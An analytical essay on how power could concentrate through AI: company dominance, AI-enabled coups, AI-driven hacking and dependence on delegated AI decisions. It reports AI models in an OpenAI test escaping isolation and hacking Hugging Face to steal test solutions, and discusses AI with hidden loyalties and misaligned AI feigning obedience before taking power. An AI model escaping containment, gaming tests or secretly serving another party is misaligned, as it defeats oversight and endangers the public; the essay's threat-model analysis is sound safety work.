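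This obstacle would weaken if one company got far ahead. 80,000 Hours describes how the first developer to automate AI research might improve its systems too quickly for others to catch up, and might limit outside access to the best ones. It could then earn more by using its best model than by selling it. If it stopped selling that model, its revenue could understate its power, because sales might fall even as the company grew more powerful.

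If AI is already moving income from workers to owners, national accounts should eventually show it. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, a smaller share than in 1970. AI may have contributed to the decline recently by replacing workers or holding down their wages. But most of the decline came before capable AI existed, and economists had already attributed it to imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people for their size. The current investment boom may also be temporarily raising profits faster than pay.

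Productivity figures could help show whether AI has become a major cause of a falling labour share. If AI were replacing enough workers to lower the national share, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. Even if AI is responsible, the share workers lose goes to owners of all kinds, and AI companies may get little of it. A falling labour share is therefore stronger evidence that workers have lost bargaining power than that any AI company has gained.

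### A company that became a government

The English East India Company, chartered by the Crown in 1600, is the best-known case of a business that went from trading to ruling. For its first 150 years it governed little in India beyond its fortified trading towns. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughal Empire over the terms of trade, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon.

By the 1750s the empire had broken up, and the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daula, had enemies among his own generals and bankers. After Siraj captured the company's base at Calcutta, the company's commander, Robert Clive, made a secret agreement with one of the generals, Mir Jafar. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 company troops defeated an army many times larger, much of which stood aside. The company made Mir Jafar ruler and received huge payments, then replaced him when he fell behind on them. His successor,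 Mir Qasim, went to war after trying to end the tax privileges of the company's traders. The company won that war too, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It could then buy Bengal's cloth with Bengal's taxes instead of silver shipped from Britain.

The company's wealth paid for soldiers and allies, but the company had also been wealthy in 1686. Its opponents had since become weak and divided. The company had an army, which its charters permitted, and support from local bankers who wanted a different ruler. The emperor's grant gave landholders and officials a lawful reason to hand over taxes to a foreign company. The directors in London could do little to restrain their men in Bengal, because letters took around six months to arrive.

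The reversal began in 1772, when military costs, a famine in Bengal and a credit crisis left the company unable to pay its debts, and it asked the British government for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which set up a governor-general and a supreme court in Bengal and required the directors to share their correspondence about Bengal with ministers. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised the company's political decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833, which left it governing India under state supervision. After the rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India in 1858.

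Parliament could do all this because the company needed loans and renewals of its charter, and only the British state could grant them. The people of Bengal had no such leverage over the company, and in 1858 one foreign ruler only replaced another.

Unlike the East India Company, a modern AI company has no army, and officials can reach its headquarters in an afternoon. But a government might depend on it as Bengal's rulers came to depend on the East India Company's soldiers. If the tax office could not work without the AI company's systems, for instance, the company would not need an army to have power over the state.

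### When wealth becomes command

The usual error on this route is to treat wealth as the power to make others obey. A forecast that "one AI company will control 10% of the world economy", for example, leaves out who would have to obey the company and what they would have to do. A testable claim might be that, until a replacement is ready, the company can make a government drop an antitrust case by threatening to withdraw the software that processes tax returns. An assessor could check that claim, and the answer would depend on how long a replacement would take, what the contract allows and whether a court could order the company to keep the service running, far more than on the company's revenue.

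Large sums buy some control. An owner can close a factory, choose which products to develop or refuse to sell to a competitor. How much power this gives the owner depends on what else the people affected can do. A café that loses its coffee supplier can easily find another, but a hospital whose only diagnostic system comes from one company may have to accept that company's terms, even if the company is small and unprofitable.

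Antitrust law is supposed to stop a company from becoming impossible to replace, but it works slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. On the tripling path, an AI company's revenue would grow from $50 billion to $12 trillion in about the same time. So antitrust, though a serious obstacle to a company growing at an ordinary pace, would be a weak one to a company growing that fast. A rich company could also weaken enforcement by spending on elections.

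A tax on profits collects little from a company while it is losing money, but more as its profits grow. Governments could also take a share of the gains in other ways. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* lists a sovereign wealth fund and changes to the tax code among the policies that Anthropic has presented in Washington.

A government that taxes AI companies heavily might come to depend on them. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI companies generate most US federal tax revenue by 2032, and a president's attempt to block a merger between two of them quietly fails. A government might well hesitate to offend companies whose taxes pay for its schools and pensions. But Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia relied on revenue from foreign oil companies and still took over their operations in the 1970s. They could do so because the oil was on their own territory and they could hire engineers to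 keep producing it. A government that seized an AI company would likewise need data centres on its own territory and people it trusted to run the models.

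## Trace the route through armed force

A government can take over an AI company because police officers and soldiers will carry out its orders. Anyone who commands enough of those people can also take over the government. Plotters have to get some armed units to act for them, keep the other units from intervening, and get officials and the public to accept the result, and people can refuse at every step. A president who wants to shut down parliament needs drivers, guards, signallers and colonels willing to pass on the order. Even dictators depend on such people to stay in power.

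AI could make it easier to gain power through armed force by replacing people who might refuse orders with machines that would not. How much this would help plotters depends on why soldiers obey them now.

### Why officers join a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail, while most scholars of coups ask why they happen. He collected data on 471 attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000 and drew on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He looked most closely at seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and one in the Soviet Union in 1991.

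According to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They backed whichever side looked likelier to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers. Singh therefore rejects an older theory that treats a coup as an election among officers, which the more popular side wins. He also rejects the theory that treats it as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, because officers on both sides belong to the same country and hope to govern it, so they rarely fight to the end.

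Singh calls this a coordination game, and Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes a definition of the term as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Suppose a colonel hears that troops have surrounded the presidential palace. Let q be his estimate of the probability that the coup will succeed. Suppose he counts ending up on the losing side, with the risk of prison and dead soldiers, as 5 units of harm, and joining plotters he despises as another 2. His expected harm is then 5(1 − q) + 2 if he joins and 5q if he resists, so he joins once q passes 0.7. His dislike of the plotters raises that threshold from 0.5, but he still joins if he expects nearly all the other colonels to, and they are making the same guess about him.

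Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won, which is why they so often head for the main radio or television station. Generals can create that impression more easily than captains. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of juntas, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and all other officers in 29%. The paper groups officers by political position, so a colonel in a ruling junta counts as elite, whereas Singh groups them by rank into generals, the majors and colonels who command the fighting units, and captains and below. The gap still supports Singh, because officers in direct command of fighting units ought to do well if coups were battles. But elite officers may also be better at judging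 when to attempt a coup, which could explain some of the gap.

Conviction seems to matter more than Singh allows. Orbach points to Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. Some undecided officers considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Officers regarded him as divine, so nobody important could go on supporting it. In the colonel's calculation, an officer who counts disloyalty as a loss of 5 or more never joins, however good the odds. A state is very hard to seize when most of its officers feel that way and know that the others do too.

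Capturing a television station also achieves less than it used to. In 2016, plotters in Turkey took over a major station and announced their victory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

### How often coups happen

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced a dataset that Powell and Thyne still update. It counts illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By late 2024 it listed 491 attempts since 1950, 245 of them successful. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports two more coups, in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, and a failed attempt in Benin, all within eight weeks. Powell and Thyne have since listed an attempt in Niger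 on 29 August 2026, which brings the total to about 495.

The data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country for one year), with roughly one coup attempt for every 25 country-years and one success for every 50. The rate varies widely by place. Bolivia alone had 23 attempts, while all of Europe had 15 of the 477 that Albrecht and colleagues counted. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh says that established democracies and established autocracies rarely if ever have successful coups. The most vulnerable countries are those in between, especially if they are poor or have had coups before.

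Singh does not know why established governments are safer. If it is because soldiers see them as legitimate and will not act against them, replacing the soldiers would remove that protection. If the reason is instead that these governments are good at catching plots early, AI might make them better at it.

A spotless record would not show that the risk is zero either. Suppose 25 established democracies have each gone 70 years without a successful coup, for a total of 1,750 country-years. By a standard statistical rule, that record would still be consistent with a risk as high as about 3 ÷ 1,750, or 0.17% a year for each country, or a little over 3% in twenty years. The record would also cover only human armies.

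Coup attempts have succeeded about half the time, but that rate is a poor guide to a new kind of plot. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) argues that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is not evidence about the governments they attack. If so, a technology that made coups easier might lead to more attempts while the success rate stayed near one half.

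The data also have gaps that matter for AI. A coup can count as a success without giving anyone lasting power. In Burkina Faso, Lieutenant Colonel Damiba took power in January 2022 and lost it to other officers eight months later. The definition covers only attempts to remove the executive, so it leaves out cases where a president sends troops to shut down parliament.

### Three coups that failed

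On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards burst into Spain's parliament and took its members hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. The plotters claimed that King Juan Carlos supported them, and several regional commanders waited to see what the others would do. The king telephoned the commanders to say he opposed the coup, and after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Milans withdrew his tanks, and Tejero surrendered the next day. The king had no troops of his own to send, but his opposition changed what each commander expected the others to do.

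The Soviet plotters of August 1991 looked much stronger. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and had detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and moved tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. According to Singh, Yeltsin's side won by creating the impression, partly through false reports, that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would not obey, called off the assault on the building at the last moment and soon gave up. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* treats the case as a puzzle because the coup failed even though the top officers supported it.

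Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. The Assembly can end martial law by majority vote, so Yoon needed to stop it from voting. One colonel held up the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. Soldiers who reached the building mostly avoided hurting the staff and citizens who blocked their way, and the special forces' commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag members out. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later.

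It matters a great deal whose orders the machines follow, and what they do when two authorities disagree. Machines that obeyed only the president would not have asked what the flight was for. Machines under Milans's command might have ignored the king, and the Soviet plotters could have ordered their assault without worrying that their forces would refuse. But machines built to obey the constitution might have refused Yoon's orders more firmly than his soldiers did, and withdrawn as soon as the Assembly voted.

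### How AI could replace obedience

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed treatment of this danger. The authors worry mainly about coups by heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They assume AI far more capable than today's, able to outperform top experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy and to control robots that fully replace soldiers. They expect such AI to raise the risk of a coup even in established democracies, for three reasons.

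One risk is that a leader could have a workforce of AI systems loyal to that leader alone. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a legitimate reason to want military systems to obey orders from the top. In one scenario, an army buys robots in a hurry because a rival power is threatening war. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, and the robots end up obeying illegal orders. A better rule is hard to write because, during a constitutional crisis, the president and parliament may each insist that the law is on their side, and a machine has to act on one view or the other.

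AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, doing their jobs well and passing every test while secretly serving somebody else. The paper considers leaders of AI companies the likeliest culprits, because a company's existing systems increasingly help to build the next ones and could pass a loyalty on. A military buyer that tested only the finished product might then find nothing wrong. In 2025 the paper judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would take too much work by too many people to stay secret. Both obstacles would weaken if AI took over the research.

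Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI much better than anyone else's. That would help them even if the army had not automated anything, because they would get better weapons research and strategic advice than the people trying to stop them. It would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, since outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were auditing. A head of government allied with an AI company could combine this advantage with legal command of the army.

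The plotters' own AI might not be loyal to them. A misaligned AI could pretend to obey, help the coup succeed and then take power for itself, much as slave soldiers overthrew some of the medieval rulers who had armed them. An AI acting on its own behalf would have great trouble raising an army, so it would do better to wait for people to give it control of one.

### Four obedient units

A calculation shows why partial automation could matter. Suppose an army has ten units, a plotter needs six of them, and each commander complies with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. The chance that exactly k units comply is C(10, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from ten. Adding the chances for six to ten units gives the plotter a 4.7% chance of getting enough units.

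Now suppose that four of the units are automated and obey the plotter. Only two of the other six have to comply, and the chance that at least two do is 1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or 58%, which is about twelve times the chance of success without automation.

On Singh's theory, the mistake in this calculation is to assume that commanders decide independently. In a real coup each of them is trying to guess what the others will do. The plotter's chances can change completely when commanders follow each other:

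| How human commanders decide | Ten human-led units | Four of the ten automated |
|---|---|---|
| Each complies with probability 0.3, independently | 4.7% | 58% |
| All comply (30% chance) or none do | 30% | 30% |
| Each joins once four other units have joined | 0% | 100% |
| Each joins once five other units have joined | 0% | 0% |

If the human commanders all move together, automated units don't help the plotter, because either every human-led unit joins or none does. If each commander waits for four other units to join, nobody in an all-human army moves first, but four automated units that obey the plotter are enough to bring in everyone else. If each commander waits for five, the same four units bring in nobody. Real commanders differ in how much support they want to see before joining, so the effect of automated units is probably somewhere between these cases.

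The automated units might also lead some commanders to join sooner, because the plotter already has four units. Others might see an attack by machines as a threat to the army itself and resist a plotter they would otherwise have tolerated. These reactions stop mattering if six units are automated and obedient, because the plotter then needs no human commander. An army that automates gradually could therefore go from fairly safe to very unsafe by automating one or two more units.

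### How far armed forces have automated

No army is publicly known to have close to four in ten of its units able to fight without people, but the United States is reorganising its forces around drones and other autonomous systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The Pentagon plans to set it up in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and an internal memo of 30 November sets near-term deadlines for the work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

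These plans do not settle how many people will be able to refuse an order. A drone unit with pilots, mechanics and people who load the weapons may have as many people who could refuse as an infantry company. To judge the risk of a coup, an assessor would want to know the fewest people who would have to cooperate for armed machines to move against a government. The new command could lower that number by putting drones from every service under one headquarters. But according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, each service will also set up its own component command. This might keep control divided.

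Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since the mid-2010s but still disagree about whether any international rules should be legally binding. The talks are mainly about the conduct of war, so even a binding treaty might not stop a president from using such weapons against parliament.

### What stands in a plotter's way

The biggest obstacle to this route today is that people still staff armed forces. Armies also have good reasons to be careful with machines that could shoot the wrong people, so a sceptic may doubt that any democracy would give machines enough firepower to make a coup possible. Forethought replies that war, or the fear of falling behind a rival, could push armies to automate before their safeguards are ready. It adds that plotters would not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep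 other forces from intervening.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. If Singh is right, those few battalions won because other officers expected them to win and stood aside. The same number of robots might not create that expectation, particularly if officers knew the rest of the army could defeat the robots.

Slow procurement gives testers and legislators time to object, but governments are trying to speed it up. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). The US Army also plans to buy autonomous systems more quickly (Myers 2026, *Army’s new command plans to streamline autonomous warfare acquisition*). Governments have sound military reasons to buy faster, since drones can go out of date within months, but this means slow procurement may not protect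 anyone for long.

Forethought recommends building military AI to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. In the ten-unit example, suppose there is an even chance that the four automated units will refuse. Since they run the same software, they all refuse or all obey, and the plotter's chance of success falls from 58% to about 29%. Four human commanders would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Forethought therefore also wants armies to buy from several suppliers, which should use AI from different developers, so that some automated units might refuse even if others obey, as separate human commanders might. If two of the four automated units come from another supplier and refuse while the other two obey, the plotter needs four of the six human-led units, and the chance drops to 7%. The calculation again assumes that the human commanders decide independently.

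Dividing command over autonomous weapons would help prevent a coup even if every machine obeyed its orders. The paper suggests that no one person should be able to direct enough of these weapons to stage one. Separate groups of machines could answer to different officers, or a large group could move only after several officials had approved the order, perhaps with a court able to veto it. The paper also proposes off-switches that work independently of the AI and, more tentatively, a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Armies may object because getting several approvals takes time in a war, and a machine that judges whether orders are legal may refuse a lawful one.

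Tests might catch a hidden loyalty before an army deploys the system. The paper accepts that detection will improve, but argues that auditors probably won't keep up if a company has much better AI than they do or denies them access to its models and training data. It recommends giving independent auditors that access and having several people review every change to the code. Auditors would then have some chance of finding a hidden loyalty before the system reached the army.

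A leader who already has great power could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought concedes this, but notes that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself and that other powerful people would lose out if oversight disappeared. Some leaders might also never think of seizing power without an easy opportunity. Yoon's failure gives the argument some support. He could declare martial law by himself but could not abolish the Assembly's right to end it, and his attempt to prevent the vote depended on soldiers who were reluctant to use force. Contract terms are probably a weaker safeguard than a constitution, because a government can threaten a supplier or find a more compliant one.

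Even a successful plotter has to govern afterwards. Forethought argues that AI workers could replace people who went on strike against the new ruler, but this would take far more automation than the coup itself, because machines would have to collect taxes, maintain power stations and unload ships as well as fight. The soldiers who seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920 met little armed resistance, but their government collapsed within days because workers went on a general strike and civil servants refused to carry out its orders.

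## Trace the route through computer intrusion

Computer intrusion would be the easiest route for an AI acting for itself to start, because it can break into a computer without anyone's consent, while a coup needs soldiers and a business needs a bank account. The harder part comes later, when the AI has to use that access to get people to do something.

Suppose an intruder wants a water company to stop building a reservoir. It has to find a flaw in software the company uses, and then get into the company's own machines. It has to stay in, though the company may notice and lock it out, and then make the managers stop the work. The intruder has power over the managers only if it can make them stop, although people often call all four stages "hacking". Until then, its access is at most a power resource.

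### Finding flaws

AI has become very good at finding software flaws. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 vulnerabilities published between January and 13 November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck says the share they exploit has held steady at about 1.4%, and VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* gives 1.9% for the first half of 2025. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes this as the same rate as for other flaws.

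But a steady share of a fast-growing total still means more attacks. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If the share stayed at 1.4% while the total passed 100,000, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 flaws by mid-November, and the monthly pace would have more than doubled after June. This estimate is rough because the percentage is rounded, but Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig 2026, *Google*).

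Finding flaws can also help defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies early access to a model with strong hacking skills so they can find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get similar tools.

### Getting in and staying in

In November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers seem to have targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The month before, Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) described a hacker who allegedly breached more than 100 companies' websites with AI agents. Researchers put the cost at about $5,000, or less than $50 per company.

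Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents in November, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that covers suppliers of electricity and drinking water. Neither caused a major disruption. Four out of five is not a reliable success rate, because reporting was voluntary and organisations could not report failed attempts they never noticed. Britain's equivalent agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It says the attacks exploit old weaknesses, such as systems with no password, but are now faster, cheaper and more persistent. A well-run central bank may still be much harder to break into.

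The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which attackers used AI or probably did. AI ran 25 of them on its own. The site counts published reports, so some of the recent increase may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention.

The best-documented intrusion began in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had no direct internet access, and their usual refusals had been reduced. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the test's solutions. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the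 intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Its staff removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials without knowing whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and it later deactivated the one that had not been released. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

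The models gained a lot of access but no power over Hugging Face's staff. A system with broader aims might have used the same access differently. The case is more worrying as evidence about containment, because a leading AI company could not keep its models inside a test built to isolate them.

In an earlier case, people chose the targets. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used its programming agent, Claude Code, to automate 80–90% of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic said the hackers got into a small number of these organisations. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the targets and the authorities. Anthropic could cut off the hackers' access to the model because it ran on Anthropic's service. A developer can't do this to hackers who run a downloadable model on their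 own machines.

AI's ability to keep access to a system after breaking in is harder to judge. Google found that the new tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, and Hugging Face removed its intruder within days. *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December an AI agent failed to get cloud credentials from the AI company Perplexity but obtained them at two other companies. These cases became public because somebody noticed the intruder, so the most successful intruders would be missing from the record.

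### From access to power

An intruder can steal something, threaten to break something, or quietly change something that other people rely on.

India's computer emergency agency has warned that AI-assisted attacks triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). A thief still has to keep the money and spend it on something that brings power. Theft is therefore only a faster way to start the route through money, and the police will be pursuing the thief. The power gained from stolen secrets also depends on what other people do with them. In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the US Democratic Party, and the party's chair resigned after WikiLeaks published them. The theft would not have removed her without publication, press coverage and the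 anger of party members.

Threats can give an intruder power-over more directly. In May 2021 a criminal group locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline and paid about $4.4 million, and the US government recovered roughly half within weeks. The criminals made the company do something it would not otherwise have done, but their power extended only to a single payment. A company may pay because that costs less than staying closed, but a government that gave up an important policy would lose much more and could not be sure the demands would stop.

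Covert influence needs the fewest further steps, because the intruder wouldn't have to hide stolen money or make anyone give in to a threat. An intruder who could change the instructions of the housing ministry's AI assistant could keep rent control off the shortlist, and officials would go on doing their jobs with the altered list. The company that supplies the assistant could do the same without breaking in. But an intruder would have to stay hidden for months and predict how officials would respond, and there is little public evidence that AI can do this.

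### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours, but repairing the control systems took much longer. A second attack, in December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States and the European Union later blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks.

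Russia had spent years trying to stop Ukraine from moving closer to the EU. Nine days after the first attack, Ukraine's free-trade agreement with the EU took effect as planned. Neither blackout is known to have won Russia any concession. By Dahl's measure, the hackers greatly affected whether the lights were on but apparently did not affect Ukrainian policy.

The hackers made no public demand, so their aim is uncertain. They may have wanted to practise, to frighten people, or to retaliate for the sabotage that had cut off power to Russian-occupied Crimea a month earlier. If they wanted practice, the attack succeeded. A blackout of a few hours is also weak evidence about what larger disruptions could achieve, and AI agents might be able to attack many utilities at once. But after the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian missiles and drones caused far longer blackouts, and Ukraine still did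 not surrender that winter.

### What stands in an intruder's way

Software repair is often too slow to keep attackers out. The security firm Tenable, summarising Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says the median time to repair a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers are much quicker, and in about seven out of ten cases of exploitation they start within a week of the flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Organisations may repair the most dangerous flaws sooner than the median. Repair works better against an intruder that someone has already noticed, because replacing passwords and rebuilding machines can end its access.

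Many utilities separate the computers that control pumps or power lines from their office computers. This slows intruders down and gives staff more time to notice them. It didn't protect the Ukrainian companies, whose attackers had months to get across, and OpenAI's isolated test environment also failed. Separation is probably most useful for delaying intruders, so it helps less if nobody is watching for them.

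Manual control limits the damage even after every other defence has failed. The Ukrainian engineers could restore power quickly because their equipment still had manual switches and they knew how to use them. A utility that removes those switches, or lays off the people who can use them, becomes easier to threaten. Automation can therefore increase an intruder's power even if AI gets no better at hacking.

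Fear of retaliation may deter governments and companies, but victims can retaliate only if they find out who attacked them. The EU did not impose sanctions for the Ukrainian blackouts until 2020. Hugging Face learned who was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, and Google has not named a group or state behind the attack on French websites. Staying hidden is harder for an attacker who wants a policy changed, because they have to make a demand, which gives investigators a clue. A misaligned AI has no territory to bomb or bank account to freeze, but if the company that runs it finds out in time, it can switch the AI off.

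Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face used it to detect the intrusion and then to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. At first, commercial models refused much of this work because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so the company had to switch to a Chinese model it could run itself. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI overall depends on how quickly each side gets it. Companies that decide who may use the best defensive models also gain some power over everyone who needs protection.

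### Could a few hackers bring down a government?

Some writers on AI governance argue that hacking tools like these let fewer people carry out a political attack. Work that once took a team of specialists might take one person and a few thousand dollars. These writers think this makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because a smaller plot has fewer members who might refuse or inform the police. Forethought adds that a skilled attacker might one day disable or seize an army's autonomous weapons.

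The premise looks right, at least for attacks on poorly defended systems. But disrupting a government does not give the attacker the right to replace it or the staff to run a country. In April 2022 the criminal group Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, knocking out tax and customs systems for weeks. It demanded $10 million, later doubled the demand, and said it aimed to overthrow the government. The new president declared a national emergency and refused to pay. No official took orders from Conti or had any reason to.

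Disruption is much more dangerous when the person causing it already has troops or an office. If a hacker working for President Yoon had shut down South Korea's phone networks, fewer legislators might have reached the Assembly in time to end martial law. Erdoğan's appeal to the Turkish public also depended on a working phone network. So easy hacking may help a president planning a coup more than it helps a small group that has no other source of power.

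### Access is not control

For AI agents, breaking into a power company is only one step towards controlling the power supply. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of getting into the water company, a 30% chance of then staying in long enough to make a serious threat, and a 10% chance that the managers then stop building the reservoir. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4%. An assessor who treated access as control would put it at 80%, more than thirty times too high. The probabilities are invented, but this mistake can only exaggerate an intruder's power, because each further step can lower the chance of success but never raise it.

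Low odds matter less to an attacker who can make many attempts. At a 2.4% success rate, an agent that threatened a thousand water companies could expect about 24 to give in. Stopping 24 reservoirs would be serious for the towns involved, but the agent would still be far from governing them.

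## Trace the route through delegated decisions

An AI system that an organisation has chosen to use doesn't have to hide, unlike an intruder, which will be locked out if the system's owners notice it. Staff give the AI access, learn to work with it and complain when it is down. If they hand it enough decisions, the AI or its supplier may gain power without seizing it, even though nobody meant to give it away.

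### How advice becomes dependence

Suppose an agency's 2,000 caseworkers decide 10,000 disability benefit claims a day. The agency buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends an answer, which the caseworkers check against their own judgement. The recommendations are mostly good, so managers make them the default. A caseworker can now accept a recommendation by pressing a button, but has to write a page of reasons to overrule it. Accepting is also safer for her career, because people blame the software if she follows a bad recommendation but blame her if she overrules a good one.

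Over the next few years the agency stops replacing people who retire. The first to leave are often those who remember how to decide a claim from the raw file, and their younger colleagues have only ever edited the system's drafts. The agency closes its training course and rewrites its forms to suit the software. Eventually it has 400 caseworkers, and even if the minister ordered it to go back to the old way, it could not do so without a huge backlog.

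Every step saved money and looked sensible at the time. The agency could have reversed the first two in a week. The loss of staff is much harder to undo, and it attracts little attention because it happens one retirement at a time.

### What a switch-off would cost

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson sets this equal to B's dependence on A, which rises with B's need and falls with B's affordable alternatives:

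P(A over B) = D(B on A)

The rule also works in the other direction, because a supplier that needs the agency's money depends on the agency. The supplier's advantage comes from how much more the agency depends on it than the reverse.

Emerson's theory has no units, but the share of work left undone after a switch-off is a rough measure of how good the agency's alternatives are. Each caseworker can decide 5 claims a day without the AI, so 400 can decide 2,000, which leaves 8,000 of the 10,000 undone. If a second supplier can take half the load, or 5,000 claims, only 3,000 are left:

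| What the agency has without its main supplier | Claims decided per day | Left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 400 caseworkers | 2,000 | 80% |
| 400 caseworkers and a second supplier | 7,000 | 30% |
| 1,000 caseworkers and a second supplier | 10,000 | 0% |
| 2,000 caseworkers, as before the AI | 10,000 | 0% |

After 20 working days, the backlog would be 160,000 claims without the second supplier and 60,000 with it. The second supplier helps only if it is independent of the first. If both rent the same developer's model, a dispute with that developer could stop them both.

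The share of claims left undone doesn't measure how much the agency needs the work. If only 1,500 of the daily claims are urgent, 400 caseworkers can handle all of those by hand, and the agency can hold out for weeks in a dispute. If somebody's rent depends on each claim, the minister may give in on the first day.

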